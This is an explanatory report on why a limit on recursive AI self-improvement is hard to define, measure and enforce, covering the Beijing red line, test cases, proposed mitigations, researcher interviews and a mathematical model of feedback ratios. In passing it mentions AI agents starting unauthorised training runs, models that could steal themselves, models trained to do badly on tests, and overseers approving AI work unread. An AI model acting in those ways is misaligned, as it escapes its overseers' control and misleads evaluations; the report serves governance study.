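# Why a limit on AI self-improvement would be hard to set and enforce

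## What a limit on self-improvement would have to specify

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. AI companies now use their own models for a large share of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Some researchers, companies and campaigners therefore want a limit on how capable any AI system may become at this work. Such a limit is hard to write as a rule that somebody could apply, partly because people often mean different things by "self-improvement".

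The argument goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good was in favour, and wrote at the start of the paper's abstract that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

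This reasoning shows at most that a better design is possible at each step, not how long each step takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of an input the machines cannot supply.

What developers do today looks less like one machine redesigning itself and more like a company handing over its work a piece at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the handover. Until 2023 employees wrote all the code. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and by 2026 AI agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.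 The company also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version. In May 2025 the average speedup was about 3 times, and in April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, since it depends on how much slack the starting code has.)

By September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from one high-level instruction, under human supervision. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that AI systems there run most of the training of new experimental models under human direction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive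 Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, that Anthropic's models recently improved as much in one year as they would earlier have improved in two. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026).

### Three things that share a name

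Whether self-improvement has begun depends on how the term is defined. ABC News found that some companies count any contribution by AI to building models, while others count only AI that does the whole job alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, reports that researchers also use "self-improvement" to mean different things.

When setting a limit, it helps to distinguish three situations. In AI assistance, people do the research and AI speeds up parts of it. In full automation, AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, even if the company keeps its staff. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps getting faster without anyone adding researchers or chips.

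AI research can be fully automated without accelerating. In a laboratory with no human researchers, progress would slow if each improvement took twice the effort of the last but made the AI only 50% more productive, because each improvement would take a third longer than the one before. Progress can also accelerate while a fixed human staff still does part of the work, if the AI's contribution grows fast enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore places the start of a self-amplifying loop at the point where gains balance growing difficulty, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

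The line between assistance and full automation is also blurry. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks what to call a process in which AI does everything except approve its own next step. People might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. Conitzer compares this with a judge deciding on bail who might never overrule an opaque system's "high-risk" label. Developers could therefore comply with a rule that only required human approval even if that approval provided very little oversight.

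### Why some people want a limit

The worry is largely that faster development would leave too little time to find out what a new model can do, build safeguards and check that they work. Suppose this work takes three months and a new generation of models arrives once a year, leaving nine months to spare. If AI makes development four times faster and the work still takes three months, the next generation arrives just as the work ends. The AI Security Institute warns in general terms that progress could become too fast for people to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards in time, including for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

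As AI does more of the work of developing AI, each generation of models has more influence on the next. Today's models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic thinks such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks well-behaved models could find safety methods that people have missed. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future.

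Outsiders might get little warning if AI progress speeds up or levels off. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. The workshop participants disagreed about which outcome to expect, and new data may not settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The report concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

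According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models called on the US government in July 2026 to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. Pacing means slowing development so that safeguards can keep up.

### Why the loop may stay slow

Sceptics of a runaway loop mostly argue that bottlenecks would limit it. If AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the whole would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming the new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

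Computing power is the most obvious candidate for the part that stays slow, because testing a new idea about training takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. More AI researchers would then mean a longer queue for the same machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the objection that a clever model cannot make a chip factory run arbitrarily fast. It also raises the possibility that the loop may fizzle out because good methods of feedback and evaluation do not grow as quickly as the rest.

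But better software gets more out of the chips a company already has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that AI able to handle the entire development cycle would start a runaway loop of software improvement. It is hard to tell from the record how far software could improve without more computing power, because past improvements in methods came while computing power was also growing and may have depended on that growth.

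By spring 2026, Claude's research judgment was good enough to improve often on a researcher's bad decisions, but seldom on good ones. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. It preferred the model's choice to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic answers that this may matter less than it seems, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and flashes of genius are rare.

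Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the self-improvement loop is so far too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but is apparently getting stronger. Their estimate gives sceptics some support, but it is not much of a guide to what will happen next. Anyone who wants a limit in place before a runaway loop begins has to write it while this dispute is still unresolved.

### Five questions for any limit

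In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the members picturing different futures.

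A speed limit is a good model of something more definite. It works because it answers five questions:

1. What does the rule measure? The speed of the vehicle. Engine power and the driver's skill also affect the danger, but the rule ignores them.
2. Where does the line lie? In a town, perhaps at 50 kilometres per hour.
3. Who measures? The police, with a camera that somebody has calibrated. The driver's word does not count.
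4. What does crossing the line trigger? A fine, or the loss of a licence.
5. Who enforces it? Police and courts, which can make an unwilling driver pay.

For AI, the first difficulty is choosing which quantity to limit. A rule against all AI assistance would outlaw what every leading developer now does, while a rule against full automation might come too late if acceleration starts when people are still doing some of the work. Choosing the level is also hard, because a town can consult crash records before it sets a speed limit, but nobody has records of runaway loops. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that most of it will happen out of public view. This also makes it hard to decide who should do the measuring, because the public depends almost entirely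 on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

The proposals differ in how severe their consequences are. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or stopping. A red line is a threshold that developers are never meant to cross, or that triggers a drastic response if they do. If a rule requires developers to stop, somebody also has to decide when work may resume. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

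Enforcement may be the hardest part. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. This report applies the same five questions to each of the cases that follow, from a red line drawn in Beijing in 2024 to a draft treaty on computing power.

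### What there is to measure

One common measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On METR's tests, which mostly use software tasks, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the top of what the existing tasks could measure.

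A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score, so that models from different years can be compared on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues used the ECI to make a rough estimate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at around 9%.

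A limit on raw training computation alone would not account for growth from better methods. *Effective compute* does, because it multiplies training computation by the efficiency gains from those methods. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. A 2026 training run that used as much raw computation as a 2019 run would therefore count as about 700 times larger in effective compute.

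Any of these measures can change too early or too late to be useful. A *leading indicator* changes before the effect it is meant to predict. Claude could get better at speeding up training code, for instance, before research as a whole gets faster. A limit based on that skill might stop a company whose research was still held up by a shortage of chips. A *lagging indicator* changes after the effect, as when a year's benchmark scores show that the pace of progress has doubled. A limit based on those scores would take effect only after the developer had crossed it.

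## The 2024 Beijing red line on self-improvement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a two-sentence limit on AI self-improvement at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing. It is the first of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The limit is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit ...", which includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four red lines rule out AI systems that seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead people about whether they could cross the other lines.

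The phrase "be able to" makes this a limit on what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), also describes a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators".

The IDAIS website lists 25 signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as well as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Three came from Chinese AI companies: the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. No government signed, and the statement is not binding. The scientists presented the red lines on the second day to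 senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

The statement does include a plan for enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. An international audit would check each country's rules against a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on passing. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories therefore proposed who would measure and who would enforce, although those institutions did not exist. They said much less about what to measure and where the line lies. The statement contains no test for self-improvement and no numerical limit on it, and the signatories called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a serious risk of anyone crossing them.

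Later meetings in the series took up some of this work. In Venice in September 2024, participants concentrated on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. In London in 2026, they focused on the nearer dangers of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and named loss of control among the challenges still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

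### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The idea reached many more people in September 2025, when campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists who worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI (The Star, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). By mid-2026 more than 300 had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Senior people from the Western companies missing from the Beijing list therefore signed this one, though as individuals.

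The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It offers only examples of red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One example is a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits this to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording differs from the Beijing text in two ways. It adds "significantly", which would allow small improvements if someone could define what counts as small. It also drops "assistance", so a human would have to authorise the improvement but would not have to take part in it.

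### Four test cases

Suppose an engineer asks a model to write the code that will train its successor, then reads the code and starts the training run. The Beijing rule allows this because a human has approved the work and helped with it. AI companies now ordinarily work this way. But the rule limits what a model should "be able to" do, not only what it does. If the same model also had the credentials to launch training runs, it could do the whole job alone, and the company might be in breach even if the model had never tried. An inspector would have to examine the company's access controls as well as the model's skill.

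Suppose the model writes a million practice problems with answers, and the company trains the next version on them. A manager approved the training run, but nobody read the problems, which are what will make the next version different. The statement doesn't specify whether approval has to cover the problems or only the run, or how long an approval lasts. The model might write problems every night, train on them and write better ones the next night, all under a permission the manager gave once in January. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" also leaves a loophole. A model could build a small program that picks out the best training data. The program would be far less able than the model that built it, so the statement's second sentence would not apply, yet the program might improve the next large model a good deal.

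In the third case, a model adjusts a compiler, the program that turns the code people write into instructions for a chip, so that training runs 5% faster. On a narrow reading, the rule does not apply, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have not changed. On a broad reading, it does apply, because the model has improved the system it belongs to by letting the company run more experiments on the same chips. But compilers have optimised code automatically for decades, so a rule that required approval for each such gain would cover a lot of software that nobody is worried about.

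In the last case, AI agents at a laboratory choose the experiments, write the code, and train and test the next model, while a manager clicks "approve" at every step without reading anything. The approval is human and explicit, so whether the laboratory complies with the Beijing rule depends entirely on what "assistance" means. The laboratory is in breach if assistance means taking a real part in the research, but it complies if paying for the chips is enough. Under the Global Call's sample line, it would comply either way. This is a bad result, because this case is the closest of the four to the runaway loop that the signatories wanted to prevent.

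This could happen even to a diligent manager. If the agents submit 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, the manager has 72 seconds for each. Refusing a proposal delays the company, while approving it has no immediate downside. If the agents' proposals have turned out well for months, reading them carefully will also start to look like a waste of time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who said that humans will become the bottleneck once AI can run complete research cycles, and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A rule that requires approval would keep a human in the process without giving that person the time or knowledge to refuse. Conitzer raises this worry about people who approve steps they no longer understand.

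### Replacing the signature with understanding

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the Beijing idea usable. They start from the observation that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" remain unclear. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, organised by the Safe AI Forum, which also runs the IDAIS meetings. (Its authors paraphrase the Beijing line as covering a system that improves "itself or other AI systems". That is broader than the original and would close the loophole for small helper programs.)

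They described two levels of AI capability and said what a developer should have in place before reaching each, but they did not define approval.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether its productivity would fall more if it stopped using AI agents in its software research than if it laid off half of its engineers and researchers. For example, a laboratory whose output would fall by 40% without the agents and by 30% without half the staff has crossed the threshold.

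By then, the company's staff should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and why they believe the models are safe, even though AI does much of the work. They should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

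The second threshold concerns speed and danger. A company reaches it when AI agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues spell out each part:

- "Quickly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
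- "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is a generous idea of little.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

Before this point, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or makes worse. They should also have security good enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software, because a stolen model could keep improving in someone else's hands. According to the paper, this threshold may never be reached, since it depends on fast, cheap improvement through software alone.

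These four safeguards are the "bare minimum" in the paper's title. The first improves on the Beijing wording because the manager who approves everything unread fails it, however many signatures there are. Someone would still have to check whether a company's staff understand what they are doing, and one draft treaty on computing power proposes audits for this purpose.

The paper is less helpful for locating a line. No company will lay off half its researchers as a test, so applying the first threshold would depend on its staff's guesses about the effect. The threshold could also give odd results. In a laboratory short of chips, losing half the researchers might barely slow progress, because the rest could keep the chips in use. Agents that were only modestly useful would then put the laboratory over the threshold. For the second threshold, the paper suggests several things to watch, such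 as the pace of improvement in methods and controlled trials of how much AI helps employees. But it declines to name a metric, because nobody can reliably forecast whether a trend in self-improvement will last beyond a year.

Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds bind no company. Two of the group, Xudong Pan and Min Yang of Fudan University, had already claimed in the title of a 2024 paper that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line", which is the other half of the Beijing sentence. But nobody was responsible for deciding whether they were right, or for acting if they were.

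### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, to learn what people who work on AI think of such proposals. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and some included direct questions about the Beijing line. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

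Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of them thought it makes the other risks worse because it speeds up everything, including the development of dangerous capabilities. The participants were not representative of AI researchers in general. Fewer than one in seven of the people invited took part, and people who have published on recursive self-improvement, or whom colleagues recommend as having thought hard about it, are more likely than most to take it seriously. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

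The same participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to govern automated research, and even the supporters expected difficulties in putting them into practice. Field and colleagues sort these difficulties into three groups.

A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to turn into something measurable, and a measurable version may not capture what the rule is meant to limit. The compiler problem came up again here, as a reason why nobody could say where self-improvement starts. Enforcement would also be hard. A researcher at a frontier company called it "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules, and some participants thought that it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The last problem is timing, because governments could block useful work by drawing a line too early, or draw it too late to help. A participant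 from a frontier company expected that any threshold fixed today might look "pretty silly" once AI had passed it without much happening.

The most fundamental of these is the specification problem. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit described it as a trade-off in which the more concrete a red line gets, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk" it is meant to prevent.

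Each change that makes a rule easier to test also gives inspectors less reason to care about the result. "No AI system may improve itself without human approval" expresses the fear quite well, but two honest inspectors could disagree about every one of the four cases above. "No AI system may do most of a company's research" is a bit firmer, though the inspectors would still argue about "most". They could test "No AI system may complete research tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours", but that rule is about the length of tasks. A model could pass the 40-hour mark at a company so short of chips that its research barely sped up. Thousands of copies of a model that stays below the mark could still transform the pace of research by each doing 30-hour tasks. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the particular tasks in the test.

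Speed limits have the same weakness, since speed is only a stand-in for danger. But the link between speed and danger is well known from experience, while the link for self-improvement is theoretical. Anyone who wants a number still faces the trade-off, including OpenAI, with its threshold of fivefold acceleration, and Anthropic, with its threshold of doubled progress.

Several of the sceptics preferred transparency measures, which almost all the participants favoured. Five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, often before anyone had asked. Participants suggested that companies should have to report how far they have automated their research and reveal more about the models they use internally. The second suggestion addresses a real problem, since half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. Reporting would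 be useful whatever one thinks of red lines, but a government that received perfect reports on an accelerating laboratory would still have to decide when the laboratory should stop.

### The case for drawing the line anyway

The Global Call for AI Red Lines argues that states should agree that certain outcomes are unacceptable before defining them precisely. Experts can then work out the details, as they have for other technologies. Its main evidence is past treaties. States negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. For AI, the Call envisages a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body of inspectors modelled on the International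 Atomic Energy Agency.

This is good evidence that rivals can agree to limits and let others check them, but weaker evidence that they could do so for self-improvement. An inspector can weigh a stockpile of nerve agent, and both sides will accept the result. Self-improvement has no equivalent measurement, and the parties would have to agree on one before inspections could start.

A better reply to the charge of vagueness is that the Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers. If a company has to demonstrate that it will not cross the line, doubtful cases count against the company. The model that trains every night on its own data would have to stop until its owner could show that people were really in control. Regulators would still need a standard for judging the demonstration, but they would not need to settle every borderline case in advance.

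A red line's crudeness can also be an advantage. One former frontier-company researcher in the interviews called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company can argue its way past a sophisticated overseer more easily than past a rule that everyone can read, provided the rule is clear enough for everyone to see when somebody has broken it. The Beijing wording is not yet that clear.

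### Which "self" is improving?

Ordinary AI development also makes models better, so a workable rule has to separate it from the recursive self-improvement that people fear. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, started a project on this with an initial grant of $875,000. It did so because there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's first essay, asks how to tell routine development apart from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

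The Institute for Security and Technology defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. This definition sorts the test cases better than the Beijing sentence does. It excludes a model that speeds up a compiler once, but includes the model that trains every night on its own data if the gains are large enough. For the model that writes training code, the answer depends on whether its successor will write the next round of code, and at the leading companies it will. The same work can therefore be routine at one company and part of recursive self-improvement at another. "Meaningfully" leaves the size of the gain open, as "significantly" does in the Global Call's version.

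The word "itself" also creates a difficulty. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which a system rewrites itself while keeping the same memories and goals. The first sentence of the Beijing line sounds like the hard form. What companies are doing is closer to the easy form, and only the second sentence, on creating new systems, covers it.

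Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and argues that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they can understand about it. The compiler is part of the self if the self includes the model's tools, but not if it is only one model's weights. The self could also be a whole fleet of agents, or a company including its people, though by that last definition every successful technology firm improves itself.

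Salvaggio's essay, drawing on a technical paper, also points to something more useful to examine, which is the automatic signal that anyone building such a loop relies on in place of a human judge. For the compiler, the signal is a time measurement, which is a very good substitute. For practice problems in mathematics, it is an answer key. There may be no good signal yet for choosing which research to pursue. In a summer 2026 experiment that Salvaggio describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

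Agents may well get better at this, and one experiment cannot show how soon. But the idea suggests where an approval rule would help most. A faster compiler doesn't need a person's approval, because anyone can time it. A manager with 400 proposals a day would do better to use tests to decide on the proposals that can be tested, and to read the few in which an AI system is the only judge of its own work.

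## A mathematical model of the point where improvement feeds itself

The Beijing statement contains no number, but several mathematical models of AI research suggest a threshold of 1. This threshold applies to a ratio that compares how much an improvement in AI helps further research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Gains compound from one generation of AI to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

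Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences built one of these models in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Its variables describe a whole research operation, including the people and the computers:

- **Capability (x)** is how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means that costs have fallen by about 1%.
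- **Baseline pace (r)** is how fast research would go without help from AI. It depends on staff, money and chips.
- **Hardening (σ)** is how quickly discoveries get harder. If σ is 2, a rise of 0.01 in capability cuts what the same effort achieves by about 2%.
- **Potential feedback (a)** is how much a rise in capability would add to research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Closure (χ)** is the share of that potential, between 0 and 1, that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system.
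- **Delay (τ)** is the time between an improvement and its effect on research. Burtsev mostly uses six months.

The pace of progress is the baseline pace multiplied by the ease of finding improvements and by the help from AI as it was one delay earlier. The critical ratio, χa/σ, is the feedback that gets through divided by how much harder improvements become to find.

### Why gains compound above 1

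Suppose a laboratory finds a training trick that puts its capability 0.01 ahead of where it would have been. That leaves one fewer easy discovery to make, so if σ is 2, the same effort now achieves about 2% less. Six months later, AI that benefits from the trick starts to help with research. If a is 3 and χ is 0.5, this adds 1.5% to productivity. The gain is smaller than the 2% loss, so research is half a percent slower than it would have been without the trick, and the lead shrinks.

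Now suppose the laboratory improves its testing, so that 80% of the potential feedback gets through. The boost becomes 2.4%, research goes 0.4% faster, and the lead grows.

The ratio is 0.75 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If research moves quickly compared with the delay, each cycle multiplies the lead by roughly this ratio, because the lead settles where the loss it causes equals the boost from the previous cycle. Over three cycles, a lead of 100 shrinks to 75, 56 and 42 in the first case, and grows to 120, 144 and 173 in the second. AI still improves in the first case because of the staff and chips, but the extra boost from each discovery fades.

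The delay limits how fast this compounding can go. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a lead can grow by at most 44% a year, however many chips the laboratory buys. More generally, capability in an economic model can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

A rule could require a minimum time between model generations, which would slow the loop even if nobody could measure the ratio. But companies could partly get around this by giving an existing model better prompts and tools.

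### No model score marks the line

The AI in the example stayed the same, and the ratio rose from 0.75 to 1.2 because the laboratory got better at using what the AI produced. Two companies could therefore run identical models, one with slow reviews and the other with fast automatic tests, and only the second might have a self-amplifying loop.

Burtsev's scenarios show how far capability and the ratio can diverge. They use a scale from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the limit of current methods). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the model and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

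| Potential feedback (a) | Highest ratio reached | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In every scenario with feedback, the ratio peaks at the same capability, about 0.2 on the scale. An inspector who tested only the AI at the peak would get the same result whether the ratio was 0.18 or 5.3.

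The table also shows that the change at a ratio of 1 is less abrupt than "critical point" suggests. If a were 2.8, the ratio would peak at 0.99, and the dates would hardly differ from those in the row for 3. Even the weakest feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years while the ratio stays far below 1. A limit at 1 would therefore permit a lot of acceleration.

A company's ratio could also pass 1 without anybody noticing. At the scenarios' baseline pace, with a ratio of 1.2, a lead would grow by only about 1.6% a year, so it would take more than 40 years to double. The compounding would become obvious only once research was moving much faster.

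Fast progress does not prove that a loop has started. A company that doubles its staff and chips will speed up, but in the basic model this scales the losses and the boosts equally, so the ratio does not change. In practice, more chips might let the company test more of its AI's ideas, which would raise χ. Forethought has suggested that companies commit to keeping software progress below a set pace, perhaps five times the recent one, unless they take special precautions. Such a limit would not show whether progress was feeding itself, but it may still be better to limit the pace if the danger is that safeguards cannot keep up.

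A single test would not be enough either. As a company uses up the easy discoveries, hardening increases and the ratio falls back below 1. A new architecture could then make new discoveries possible and push the ratio above 1 again.

A competing theory puts the threshold inside the AI. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a machine below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than itself. They argue that, similarly, an AI can't keep improving entirely by itself unless it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that today's models can do this. An inspector could in principle look for this ability in a model, but Zhang and colleagues have no single measure for it. The ability may also matter less at a company where AI builds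 separate successors and people check the results, because that process doesn't depend on any model understanding itself.

### Crossing the line together

Companies learn from each other's papers, use the same software and hire each other's staff. Burtsev therefore extends the ratio to groups. Suppose there are two laboratories, and a gain of 100 at either one leads to a gain of 70 at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 40 at the other. Each has a ratio of 0.7 by itself. But if both start with 100, each gets 70 from its own work and 40 from its neighbour's, which makes 110. In the following cycle each has 121. The pair has a ratio of 1.1, although neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone. (For larger groups, the ratio is the spectral radius of the matrix of transfers, which is the factor by which the whole network multiplies gains in the long run.)

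In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations whose ratios are all below 1 share their improvements freely. They get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, despite 20% less research effort than in the reference case. In another, three closed laboratories share little, and the same step takes 6.1 years, even though the leader starts with a ratio of exactly 1.

In the first scenario, no company would breach a limit applied to each company separately, so the limit would fail even if every company wanted to comply. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole field, but it would then have to either decide which laboratory should stop or restrict the sharing of research.

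### How close the estimates are to 1

Economists ask nearly the same question in terms of the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in March 2025, defined those returns as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles.

They illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers that share a fixed stock of chips and each write one paper a month. The first AI writes two papers, which takes two months and makes AI efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes twice as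 many papers as the last, which corresponds to returns of 1.

This condition closely matches Burtsev's. In Forethought's later model, the returns are λα/β, where λ adjusts for researchers duplicating each other's work, α is the weight of thinking relative to running experiments, and β is how fast improvements get harder to find. If Burtsev's capability is the logarithm of software quality, then λα is the feedback and β is the hardening. The main differences are that Forethought assumes AI already does all the research and its basic model has no delay.

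Nobody has directly measured the returns for AI that does its own research. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on an estimate for image recognition, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They guessed that the figure for AI software in general was between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stopped growing.

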